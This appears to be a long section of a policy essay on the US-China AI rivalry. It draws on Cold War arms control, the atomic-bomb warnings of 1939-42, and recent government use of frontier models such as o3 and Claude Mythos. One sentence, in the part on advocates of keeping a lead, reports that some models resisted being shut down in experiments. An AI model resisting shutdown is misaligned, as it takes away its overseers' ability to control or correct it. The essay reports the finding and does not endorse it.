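### Words for a crisis

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a Soviet officer in Cuba ordered an American U-2 spy plane shot down against Moscow's wishes. Jervis writes that this convinced Kennedy the crisis was too dangerous to continue. The historian Arthur Schlesinger, whom Jervis quotes, attributed Kennedy's urgency to fear of human error, not of Khrushchev's intentions.

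When a military incident occurs, a government that thinks only about enemy intentions has to read it as an order from the top. If the government also recognises that the act could be unauthorised, it can check that explanation, and from 1963 Washington and Moscow had a hotline for doing so. Schelling told Congress in 1969 that people had come to see "accidental war" as mainly a problem of information and decision, not of mechanical failure. On that view, direct communication between leaders may prevent more wars than more reliable equipment.

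Something similar could happen with AI. If one country's software agent broke into another's power grid without orders, the two governments would need to distinguish the unauthorised act from a deliberate attack. American and Chinese officials who discuss AI could agree in advance on what evidence each would expect from the other. An aggressor could still call a deliberate attack an accident, but such an agreement could make that claim easier to test.

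### How the ideas reached Moscow

A shared doctrine has to originate in one country and then spread to another. Adler argues that nuclear arms control started with an American "epistemic community", a network of experts whom others accept as authorities and who share beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a policy aim. Its prominent members included physicists who had worked in wartime laboratories and economists interested in strategy. They disagreed about much, but they were united in opposing those who thought the United States should prepare to win a nuclear war.

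Adler describes a process rather like evolution. The experts produced ideas, the American government selected some as the basis for negotiations, and those ideas then spread to the Soviet Union and ended up in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. The journal *Daedalus* helped at the start by devoting its autumn 1960 issue to arms control, and an enlarged edition of 20,000 copies sold out the following year.

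The ideas also spread through personal contact. At the Pugwash conferences, scientists from East and West met to discuss nuclear dangers. The American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann contributed a paper on missile defence and the arms race to the Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in early 1964. A smaller Soviet-American study group began meeting in 1965 and continued for ten years.

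Soviet views changed slowly. In the early 1960s, analysts at RAND saw no interest in technical arms control among Soviet military planners, and another observer noticed some change only after the Cuban crisis. The treaty came eight years after the Udaipur conference. If far more capable AI is between two and ten years away, a similar exchange might finish too late. But today's experts can start from concepts that Schelling's generation had to work out.

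Adler lists other reasons for Soviet leaders to sign. They thought the Americans had a strong technological lead, and they knew that missiles carrying several independently aimed warheads were coming. They wanted to lock in equality with the United States, improve relations with the West and save money.

Those motives might have produced an agreement without any scientists' conferences, but a government that wants to save money still has to decide which weapons to limit. Limiting defences is a strange choice unless both sides accept that one side's defences can provoke the other into building more missiles. The experts' influence is therefore easier to see in what the treaty limited than in Moscow's decision to sign one.

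### Uncertainty as a reason to cooperate

Eric Drexler, who also wants rivals to cooperate, thinks uncertainty can help them do it, whereas the argument so far has mostly treated uncertainty as a danger. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (2025), he argues that no government can be justifiably confident of winning, so a settlement looks better than gambling on the race.

He expects this uncertainty to last. Experts disagree about what today's AI can do, and new weapons often perform unexpectedly in war. Governments also don't know what their rivals know or have stolen. Chinese hackers in the Volt Typhoon operation had been inside critical American infrastructure for years before anyone discovered them in 2023.

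Suppose winning a race is worth 10 to a country, losing it is worth −20 and a cooperative settlement is worth 2. Racing is then better than settling only if the country's chance of winning is above 73%. If both countries put their chances at 50%, both prefer the settlement. Now suppose a reliable forecast gives one of them an 80% chance. That country expects 4 from racing and now prefers it to the settlement. Its rival expects −14 and may consider any attack that would leave it better off than that. Drexler raises the possibility of a nuclear explosion high above the sea, whose electromagnetic pulse would destroy data centres far inland without directly killing anyone.

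A precise forecast of who will win could therefore remove the incentive to cooperate. Drexler warns that the prospect of gaining such confidence "could itself create existential risk". He sees what Pruet and colleagues regard as false stability more as an opportunity for real stability.

However, governments can be overconfident even when the outcome is uncertain. If each country in the example privately gives itself a 75% chance of winning, both will race, even though they can't both be right. Drexler's argument depends on leaders recognizing how little they know, and he accepts that different governments can read the same uncertainty very differently. A government that fears its rival may be about to gain a decisive advantage may also attack because it is unsure.

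The best reply to Drexler is that a forecast can describe a danger without predicting a winner. A forecast that AI will make every country's submarines easier to find would worry every navy, whereas "our navy will find theirs by 2035" gives one of them a reason to race. Rivals could openly discuss the dangers they share while leaving the likely winner uncertain.

Drexler's proposals are compatible with this. He thinks AI's long-run capabilities are easier to predict than next year's. He wants to keep the uncertainties that encourage caution while adding "domains of stabilizing knowledge". One of his tools is structured transparency, which lets rivals verify agreed facts about a weapon system without revealing its sensitive details.

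In practice, it would be hard to separate forecasts of the dangers from forecasts of who will win. A ministry that reads a public forecast about submarine detection will ask its own analysts who is likely to develop it first. Even National Inference Compute, which might calm worst-case fears, would also rank countries. The reply is most convincing for dangers that a lead doesn't protect against, such as losing control of AI, and least convincing for submarine detection, where a lead would be valuable.

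In his long-run forecast, Drexler expects AI to make software secure first, then to provide tools for transparency, and then to expand manufacturing enormously. He expects verifiably defensive weapons in overwhelming numbers only after that. Until those weapons are built, the new factories could just as well produce weapons for attack.

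## Two dissenting views: there is no AI arms race, or falling behind is the greater danger

People who fear exposure and those who put their hopes in forecasting both assume that an AI arms race is under way or close, and that governments should want to avoid it. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, denies that there is an arms race. Senior Trump administration officials think there is one and say the greater danger is losing it.

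### Scharre's test

Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, uses as his test Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race as abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more countries at the same time, caused by their rivalry rather than by domestic politics. The countries must also have roughly comparable capabilities, and foreign and defence policies that depend heavily on each other.

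Wallace put normal growth in military spending at 4–5% a year after inflation. In an arms race, spending grows by more than 10% a year and can grow by 20–25%. A budget that grows by 4.5% a year takes about 16 years to double, while one that grows by 25% takes about three.

Scharre accepts that the United States and China arguably meet Wallace's other conditions, but he found that military spending on AI was far too small to count as an arms race. Bloomberg Government had identified about $5 billion for AI research and development in the Pentagon's 2020 budget, roughly 0.7% of a total of more than $700 billion. He thinks "security dilemma" describes the situation better, since states can make each other less safe without an abnormal rise in spending.

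The test is not very sensitive to a race in one small part of a budget. Suppose AI starts at 0.7% of military spending and doubles every year while everything else stays flat. Annual growth in total spending would not exceed 10% until the fifth year, when AI spending would be 32 times its original level. The answer may be different if Wallace's threshold applies to AI spending alone, because the Pentagon's AI request grew by about 31% a year between 2021 and 2024.

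The test also leaves out private money, which pays for most AI. Scharre argues that including it would make the term "arms race" even less accurate, because most private investment has nothing to do with weapons. That is a good reply if civilian and military AI are separate. But if a company's general-purpose model can also help a navy design sensors, rivals could increase their military capabilities quickly while their defence budgets barely rose.

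### A contest of adoption

In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Scharre said the United States and China were in an "adoption competition", a contest over which armed forces can find good uses for AI and reorganise themselves around it. A couple of years earlier, Bloomberg had put AI spending at about 1% of the US defence budget. Scharre said the Pentagon's spending showed that its first priority was the Joint Strike Fighter, even if its leaders might say it was AI.

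He estimated that the US military was at least five years behind the best available AI, and perhaps ten. A gap of six to twelve months between American and Chinese laboratories would then matter very little. For example, if Chinese laboratories were a year behind American ones, but Chinese forces used AI three years behind their own laboratories' best while American forces were five years behind theirs, the Chinese forces would have technology a year newer than the Americans'.

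Many of the people Pruet and colleagues interviewed also thought adoption would be decisive. Richard Danzig, the former navy secretary, compared the armed forces to a person at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut". In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Annett and Giordano report that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, has said the department historically deployed too little AI.

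The Cipher Brief gave some of the practical reasons in 2026. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, said that most programmes get stuck between a prototype and a system that troops can trust. The programmes need clean data, secure places to run, clear lines of authority and connections to older equipment not designed for AI. Most military AI also needs an internet connection, which an enemy would quickly try to cut.

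If Scharre and Danzig are right, an impressive demonstration will not change much by itself, because access was never the main obstacle. Their argument is weaker for weapons science. An army has to retrain its units and rewrite its tactics to use drones well, but a weapons laboratory may be able to use a new model as soon as its scientists have secure access. A rival might then respond to the research years before any navy deployed a new sensor at sea.

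### What carries over from the Cold War

The phrase "arms race" also suggests a comparison with nuclear weapons, which AI only partly resembles. Scharre compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, technologies with uses in almost every industry. States would want AI even if they had no rivals, and limits on it could deprive them of economic growth and better medicine as well as weapons.

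Private companies also build AI, and they can refuse a government's terms. Anthropic, an American AI developer with a $200 million Pentagon contract, would not waive its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. According to The Cipher Brief, the Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, a designation it had previously reserved for foreign adversaries.

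AI spreads quickly too. A finished model is a set of numbers that a thief can copy or its owner can publish. Rivals can also train their own models on a better model's answers. In September 2026, US agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (the small units of data that models process) from American systems, according to The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*.

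Finally, AI is hard to count or even detect. After the Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive traces on paper filters. Even then, some senior Americans did not believe the Soviets had the bomb until they saw other intelligence. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* doubts that AI will have an equivalent to those radioactive traces.

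The comparison is still useful despite these differences. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that scholars tend to agree with Scharre that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, mainly because AI has so many uses. But several warn that AI's military applications could produce one.

Hatz argues that much of the analogy's value does not depend on close similarity. Cold War theories of deterrence and stability give analysts precise terms for describing how AI differs, and analysts can also learn from the period's failures. The Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed to the United Nations in 1946, would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear activity. According to one work in her review, Moscow rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance.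 A rival is likely to take the same view of AI rules that lock in an American lead.

Methods of nuclear arms control apply less well to AI. Inspectors can count missiles but not copies of a program. Many researchers therefore look to advanced chips, which, like uranium, are a scarce physical input that governments might track. But chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and controlling them does little once someone has released a trained model.

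Second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, remains central. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that states confident of retaliating have less reason to take risks with AI in their nuclear systems. A state that fears losing its missiles may be more tempted to automate its warning systems to respond faster. He acknowledges that there is too little evidence to test this yet. If he is right, AI that made submarines easy to find could both threaten the submarines and give their owner a reason to hand more nuclear decisions to machines.

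Horowitz also expects psychology and organisational behaviour to matter more than the technology. When a technology is new, people often think it works better than it does, and they stop looking for its errors. Later they may trust it too little. So even a military that adopts AI successfully can be in danger if its confidence in the system grows faster than the system's reliability.

### The case for keeping a lead

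Scharre advised governments to avoid claims of an "AI arms race" because such claims could encourage other countries to take shortcuts. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, used that phrase in its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. The memo, which Secretary Pete Hegseth signed, says that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It does not define alignment, which usually means getting an AI system to do what its operators intend.

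The strategy requires officials to make new commercial models available within 30 days of public release, and all three million of the department's personnel are to have access to leading models. Suppliers must accept contracts that allow "any lawful use". One of seven priority projects aims to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Project leaders must report every month on how fast their projects are moving.

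Hegseth and Scharre agree more than their vocabulary suggests. The strategy treats adoption rates as "decisive variables", which is close to Scharre's view of what the contest is about. If the Pentagon could cut its delay from five years to 30 days, a laboratory lead of a few months would begin to matter on the battlefield. But the strategy also requires rebuilding tactics around a new model, which is much harder than giving it to staff within a month.

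The published text never names China or describes a rival's programme, although classified annexes may. It attributes the race to accelerating innovation in America's private sector. On Wallace's definition, that sounds more like a domestic cause than a response to a rival.

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, has been more explicit about China. In June 2026 he called China getting ahead America's biggest risk on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter", and that even the large US defence budget would not protect the country. On 20 November, after Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions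 should involve humans, Bessent says*).

In the same interview, Bessent said that every AI-based attack now seen comes from Chinese models, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos*. That claim is hard to reconcile with a case in Dodge and Hochberg (2026), *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, which shares his concern about China. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code software, a product of the American lead in AI, to carry out most of an espionage campaign against about thirty targets.

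Dodge and Hochberg, writing in a think-tank journal, give a fuller version of the deterrence-model argument that restraint invites exploitation. They say China wants international limits on AI because it intends to cheat, knowing that American courts and agencies will make American companies obey, and because a general slowdown would give it time to catch up in advanced models and chips. They cite Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet conduct under nuclear arms control as precedents.

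Their case depends heavily on how long cheating would go unnoticed. Suppose American laboratories are 12 months ahead and both countries agree to work at half speed for two years. If China secretly continues at full speed, it gains half a month every month and catches up by the end. If inspectors discover the cheating after six months, the American lead is still nine months. The United States could therefore tolerate an imperfect agreement if it expected to catch violations quickly.

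Dodge and Hochberg think it could not, because the same model can draft a legal brief and then a fraudulent email without any change an inspector could see. (They say the AI model Claude wrote most of this part of their article and they edited it.) Hatz cites a more hopeful analysis by Baker, who thinks verification could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons if inspectors focused on chips and governments developed the methods in advance. Dodge and Hochberg want to slow China by restricting its access to chipmaking tools and other industrial inputs, which also requires governments to know where physical equipment goes.

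Scepticism about traditional arms control does not have to lead to a race either. Perry World House's collection also describes traditional arms control as a poor fit for AGI, but it proposes new arrangements, including an "AI cartel" that would distinguish military from civilian applications.

### China's proposals and the American lead

Beijing publicly presents itself as an advocate of cooperation. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang opened a conference in Shanghai by presenting a Global AI Governance Action Plan. According to Dodge and Hochberg's hostile account, the plan calls for international cooperation, technology sharing and common rules, and it came with a proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization. Horowitz notes that China, like the United States, Britain and France, has also stated that it will not integrate AI into key decisions about nuclear weapons.

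Dodge and Hochberg see the plan as an attempt to write the rules and delay the leader. The plan alone is not enough to tell whether they are right, because a government might publish it out of fear of AI or to gain time to catch up. Their evidence about China's intentions comes mostly from its record on trade agreements and industrial policy, where the motives for cheating may differ from those in an agreement to prevent a shared disaster.

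Bessent draws the opposite conclusion from the same American lead. In May 2026 he said that Washington could have useful talks with Beijing "because we are in the lead" (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). Bessent, Dodge and Hochberg could all be right that being behind makes China keener to negotiate, but they disagree about whether the United States should take advantage of that or refuse to be slowed down.

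Scharre thinks a year's lead in AI models means nothing to armed forces that are five years behind in adopting them, whereas Bessent thinks nothing would matter more than China pulling ahead in AI. Scharre is describing today's military institutions, while Bessent seems to have a much larger lead in mind. Evidence of slow adoption today counts against treating every new Chinese model as a military emergency, but it does not rule out the outcome Bessent fears.

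Bessent's view could also be dangerous if Beijing shared it. Katzke and Futerman expect that belief to push a rival into racing or attacking. The case for a lead is more persuasive when the lead protects Americans without threatening China's survival, as better software security might.

### Haste and guardrails

Scharre thinks military AI is dangerous even without an arms race. His main worry is that armed forces will put systems into use before testing them properly. He gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect. That effect later caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 service members.

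A slow bureaucracy offers little protection against hasty deployment. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to go from conception to first operational deployment, yet the Pentagon began producing it before the first test flight. An armed force could likewise spend years failing to adopt AI and then rush an unreliable system into service.

Scharre also fears a race in speed. If one side lets machines make decisions faster than people can, the other may feel forced to follow, even if the machines' decisions are worse. Stock exchanges can halt trading when automated systems cause a sudden crash, but nobody has the authority to pause a war. He expects any shift to machine decision-making at that speed to take decades.

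The 2026 strategy makes his worry about testing more pressing. It orders officials to eliminate "blockers" in several areas, including test and evaluation, and creates a board that can waive requirements not set by law. Hegseth said "we are blowing up these barriers", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The wording could mean faster tests or fewer tests, and the Osprey's record shows how much the difference matters.

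Advocates of a lead also make concessions. Dodge and Hochberg accept that finding some way to control the spread of the most advanced AI is very important, partly because some models have resisted being shut down in experiments. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. The two governments had also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. On 20 November Bessent praised a further agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

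Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The measures Bessent supports largely avoid that conflict because none limits how capable a system either country may build.

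## Do governments speed up military programmes when shown a new capability?

If Scharre is right that armed forces absorb technology slowly, showing officials a powerful new AI model should change their research programmes very little. People who worry about showing officials such models expect a large effect. Two groups of cases help test these expectations. Between 1939 and 1942, scientists told the American, British and Soviet governments that an atomic bomb might be possible, and historians can date most of what followed. In 2025 and 2026, American weapons laboratories and intelligence agencies gained access to frontier models, though much of what they did with them is secret.

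Adoption is easy to confuse with acceleration. An agency adopts a tool when its staff start to use it, but its research accelerates only if results arrive sooner than they otherwise would have. For example, a laboratory that uses AI to draft its safety paperwork has adopted AI, but may not finish its next weapon any sooner.

### Four warnings about the atomic bomb

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that the physicist Leo Szilard had drafted. Einstein warned that a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium might lead to "extremely powerful bombs of a new type". He wrote that one bomb, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port, but that it might be too heavy for an aircraft. He added that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. He asked for permanent contact between the government and the physicists, a supply of ore,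 and help in finding money for experiments.

Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew Roosevelt, took him the letter on 11 October, after war had begun in Europe. Roosevelt told an aide that it required action. Ten days later, an Advisory Committee on Uranium met under Lyman Briggs, the head of the National Bureau of Standards. The government provided $6,000 for experimental materials but did little more for months. The United States was neutral, nobody knew how much uranium a bomb would need, and some officials involved were more interested in using uranium to fuel submarines.

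Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, were free to work on uranium because British security rules kept them out of secret radar research. In March 1940 they calculated that a bomb made of uranium-235, the rare form that splits most easily, might need only about a kilogram. This new estimate meant that an aircraft might carry the bomb after all, though it was far too low, since a bare sphere needs roughly 50 kilograms to sustain an explosive chain reaction. Frisch and Peierls had no evidence that Germany was building a bomb. They reasoned that German scientists could read the same published physics, that no defence would work, and that the best reply would be to threaten to use a similar bomb.

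The Frisch-Peierls memorandum reached Henry Tizard, a senior scientific adviser to the government, and a committee later known as MAUD first met on 10 April 1940. Although Britain was at war and within three months faced the threat of invasion, the committee spent more than a year getting universities and companies to check the physics and engineering. Its report of July 1941 estimated that 25 pounds of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT, that a plant would cost about £5 million, and that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. Churchill approved the project at the end of August.

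The committee had been sending its findings to Briggs. When Mark Oliphant, the head of the Birmingham physics department, flew to the United States that summer to ask why nobody had replied, he discovered that Briggs had put the findings in his safe. Oliphant then made the case to American physicists himself. In early October, the official report reached Vannevar Bush, who ran Roosevelt's new scientific research office. Bush saw the president on 9 October 1941, nearly two years after Sachs had delivered Einstein's letter. Roosevelt approved a much larger research effort, and in June 1942 he approved building production plants.

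The MAUD report was one of several reasons the American programme sped up. American chemists had identified plutonium early in 1941, which opened a second route to a bomb. Bush had money and access to the president that Briggs lacked. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor two months after the October meeting. The programme might well have grown without the British report, though probably later.

In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that their governments had made the work secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to build a uranium bomb without delay. Soviet intelligence already had better evidence, because its agents in London had obtained the MAUD findings the previous autumn. The government ordered uranium research to resume in September 1942, during the battle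 of Stalingrad, but kept it small until after Hiroshima. It is unclear how much Flyorov's letter contributed to the decision.

| Warning | Reached officials | First official step | Commitment to build a bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein's letter | October 1939 | After 10 days | After about 32 months |
| Frisch–Peierls memorandum | March 1940 | Within weeks | After about 18 months |
| MAUD report, in Britain | July 1941 | After about six weeks | Within two months |
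| MAUD report, in the United States | October 1941 | Within a week | After about 8 months |
| Flyorov's letter | April 1942 | After about 5 months | After about 40 months |

All three governments acted within months of a warning, but then took much longer to commit large sums. Einstein had described a possibility, and officials moved much faster once the MAUD committee had estimated how much material a bomb needed, what it would cost and when it could be ready. An AI demonstration that produced a costed design for a submarine detector would resemble the MAUD report, while one that showed how well a model answers physics questions would be closer to Einstein's letter.

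These cases are also a biased sample, because the letters are famous for the programmes that followed them. Germany received an early warning too, but did not start a crash programme. The chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to its war ministry about nuclear explosives in April 1939, months before Einstein signed his letter. The army organised research that autumn, but by early 1942 it had decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and it gave up control of the project.

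### OpenAI's models at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the first atomic bombs, was among the first to put a frontier model on a classified computer. In January 2025 it announced that it would install OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, on a supercomputer called Venado (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Researchers from the two other American nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share the machine. OpenAI's o3 model was running on Venado by the end of August, according to a second announcement (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025).

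The announced uses included guarding against biological threats and studying how plutonium ages. The United States needs the plutonium research to know whether its existing warheads still work. This work is more maintenance than a search for new weapons, although the laboratory also mentioned "other pressing national security research areas" without naming them.

Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, said on a visit that AI could do in months what once took years. He was speaking about science in general and was promoting OpenAI's product. Jason Pruet, who ran the laboratory's National Security AI Office when it announced the partnership, said the models offered a chance at contributions that had "seemed impossible just a few years ago". He later moved to OpenAI. The paper by Pruet and colleagues makes more cautious claims about how far AI will speed up military science.

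Much of this work was already under way. Los Alamos says it had always planned to move Venado to a secure network, and staff across the national laboratories were using OpenAI's models for hundreds of applications before o3 arrived there. The partnership gave weapons scientists a better tool for research they were already doing. It may have made that research faster, but neither announcement gives before-and-after times for any task.

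### The Genesis Mission

A much larger effort followed in November 2025, this time with the stated purpose of acceleration. The executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), compares the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. It directs the Department of Energy, which owns the weapons laboratories, to build a single AI platform on the federal government's scientific data. The order presents this as part of an effort to win a race for AI dominance, so rivalry was a motive in addition to any capabilities officials had seen in the models.

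The Department of Energy (2025) set a goal of doubling the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. If productivity doubled over ten years, growing at a constant rate, scientists would complete about 14 years' worth of work at today's pace. That is ambitious, but far less than the century of military science in a decade that Pruet and colleagues imagine.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear warheads, responded quickly. It asked companies and universities for ideas on "self-improving AI models for advanced physics and engineering", with answers due by 23 January 2026, according to the NNSA. The American Nuclear Society's *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026) reports that demand for the agency's experiments is growing, but its methods for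 designing, documenting and analysing them are slow. The agency therefore wants AI agents to schedule experiments, adjust them as they run and combine live readings with simulations, so that each test yields as much information as possible.

Tri-Valley CAREs, a group that monitors the Livermore laboratory, lists other work connected to nuclear weapons, including finding new materials, making old weapons records searchable, and helping with safety paperwork and production planning. The group wants the government to disclose the projects' scope, funding and links to classified programmes. Those details would help show whether Genesis is speeding up weapons research or mostly improving the related administration.

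Funding so far suggests a civilian focus. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2026), a call for research proposals issued in March, offered about $294 million from offices that cover basic science, critical minerals, electricity, fossil fuels, nuclear power and environmental clean-up. The NNSA, the department's weapons agency, was not among them, but it can pay for AI from its own, much bigger budget.

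### A larger weapons budget

The administration requested $27.4 billion for nuclear weapons work in fiscal 2027, which ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) put at 35% above the year before. According to the Department of Energy, the request supports seven simultaneous warhead programmes, repairs to old production sites, and a return to making 80 plutonium cores a year as close to 2030 as possible. Governments planned most of this work before any laboratory had a frontier model on a classified network, so the increase is weak evidence that exposure to AI speeds up military research.

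Spending on information technology and cybersecurity would rise by 36%, to $935 million, according to Legis1's summary of a Congressional Research Service report. The whole weapons budget would rise at almost the same rate. AI spending may appear under other headings, but this line is not evidence that the agency is shifting money from factories to computing.

One new activity is closer to what people fear will happen when a capability is exposed. The Rapid and Advanced Capabilities subprogramme, which Congress authorised in the defence act for fiscal 2026, will pursue design, prototyping and "accelerated testing" of new systems. It could become a customer for AI-assisted design, but the wish to build prototypes faster long predates the AI models at Los Alamos.

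Warhead schedules have not visibly moved either. Williams (2026), the head of the NNSA, told a House committee in April that the W87-1 warhead was "on track" for a first unit in the early 2030s and that production of the W93 would start in the mid-2030s. He also reported faster weapons deliveries, but these depend heavily on factories. Eight months with o3 would be too short to change a programme that lasts more than a decade, so these dates are more useful as a baseline for judging later claims than as evidence of o3's effect.

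### New names and old programmes at the Pentagon

The Pentagon has reorganised its AI work repeatedly since 2025. In August 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office under Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering. Feinberg presented the move as a way to carry out the White House's AI Action Plan, in a memo quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). The Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW's Innovation Ecosystem* describes a further change that put several other innovation bodies under Michael.

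At the same time, a wave of leaders and technical staff left the office, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm*. MeriTalk's *DoD CDAO to Cut CTO Directorate in FY2026 Budget* reports that the office also abolished its chief technology officer's directorate, which had received more than $340 million for fiscal 2024. An official said the effect would be minimal because other directorates had their own technical staff. Even if the official was right, the office was cutting a technical unit in the same year that the administration called for faster adoption.

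Headline budget figures can overstate spending on AI itself. The Pentagon's fiscal 2026 request included its first separate line for autonomy and AI, worth $13.4 billion. Most of it was for uncrewed aircraft, vehicles and vessels and their supporting software. According to MeriTalk, $200 million, or about 1.5%, was specifically for AI and automation.

Access to models did expand quickly. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a service through which its AI office, the CDAO, offers staff Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. In July 2026 the Pentagon gave Accenture an $821 million task order to integrate and maintain its War Data Platform, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. Andrew Mapes, an official in the AI office, had said in an interview for Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* that none of the AI tools would succeed "if we don't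 have our own data house in order". Adopting AI leads to spending on data, which may speed up research later, but much of that money pays for work that faster models would not eliminate.

The department renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*. The change implements a September executive order telling agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official writing. Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) explains that the order defines the new term as covering the same technologies as the old one. The office's programmes continue unchanged. A rival that took the new name as a response to some startling advance would greatly overestimate what had happened.

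Several of those programmes are older than frontier models. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* traces American military AI back to DART, a planning tool used to organise the transport of troops and supplies in the 1990s. Project Maven, which uses AI to identify targets in surveillance data, began in April 2017, two months before Google researchers published the design behind today's large language models.

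The Belfer Center also cites an estimate that worldwide military spending on AI doubled from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 may have contributed, but governments had set many of those budgets before then. The centre also cites a forecast of $38.8 billion for 2028, which implies slower growth of about 33% a year.

### Claude Mythos

Officials' response to Claude Mythos is the clearest example of how they react to a specific capability. Anthropic introduced the model in April 2026 and said it was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The company thought the model too dangerous for general release, so it gave a preview to about 40 organisations under Project Glasswing.

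The Pentagon was then trying to exclude Anthropic from military work and had designated it a supply-chain risk in February. A California judge temporarily blocked one version of the designation in March, but an appeals court in Washington let the blacklist stand in April, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 19 April that the National Security Agency (NSA), a Defense Department agency that collects foreign communications, was using Mythos anyway. A source close to the White House's talks with Anthropic had said that refusing the technology would be a "gift to China", according to The Decoder's *The White House weighs whether Anthropic's Mythos is too valuable*. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, later personally approved a contract for the NSA.

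The NSA wanted Mythos partly because it worked on older chips. American intelligence agencies did not have enough of Nvidia's newest chips to run current models from OpenAI and others on their classified networks. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, citing the New York Times, adds that the White House approved $9 billion for new AI chips, subject to agreement by Congress. That is the largest sum anyone has linked to the agencies' use of frontier models. The new chips would remove a shortage affecting several suppliers' models, so at most part of the money can count as a response to Mythos.

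The work soon went beyond defence. The Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations and that Anthropic had placed about six engineers at the agency to adapt it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* notes that it is not publicly known whether those engineers take part in live operations. A New York Times account from August, a version of which appeared in the Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*, was more cautious, saying that the NSA had permission to use Mythos experimentally. The agency was testing American military networks and looking for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Officials still wanted to find out whether the model could break into the best-protected foreign systems. A recently departed senior official said that giving up Mythos would be like "unilateral disarmament".

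These reports rely on unnamed sources, and the NSA would neither confirm nor deny the Financial Times story, but the accounts are consistent. Together they describe an agency that found offensive as well as defensive uses for the model within months of seeing it, despite an official ban and a public quarrel with the supplier. The atomic committees took longer to get that far because they had to check whether the weapon was possible, while NSA staff could try the model themselves.

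The same model reportedly made Washington more willing to talk to Beijing about AI. In May, before Trump's state visit to China, officials told the Los Angeles Times that the two governments were exploring an emergency channel for AI because Mythos had alarmed them both. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said he had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the AI talks he had helped start, but that it had not seemed very interested. "That's all changed in the past few weeks," he said. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, said Mythos had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair".

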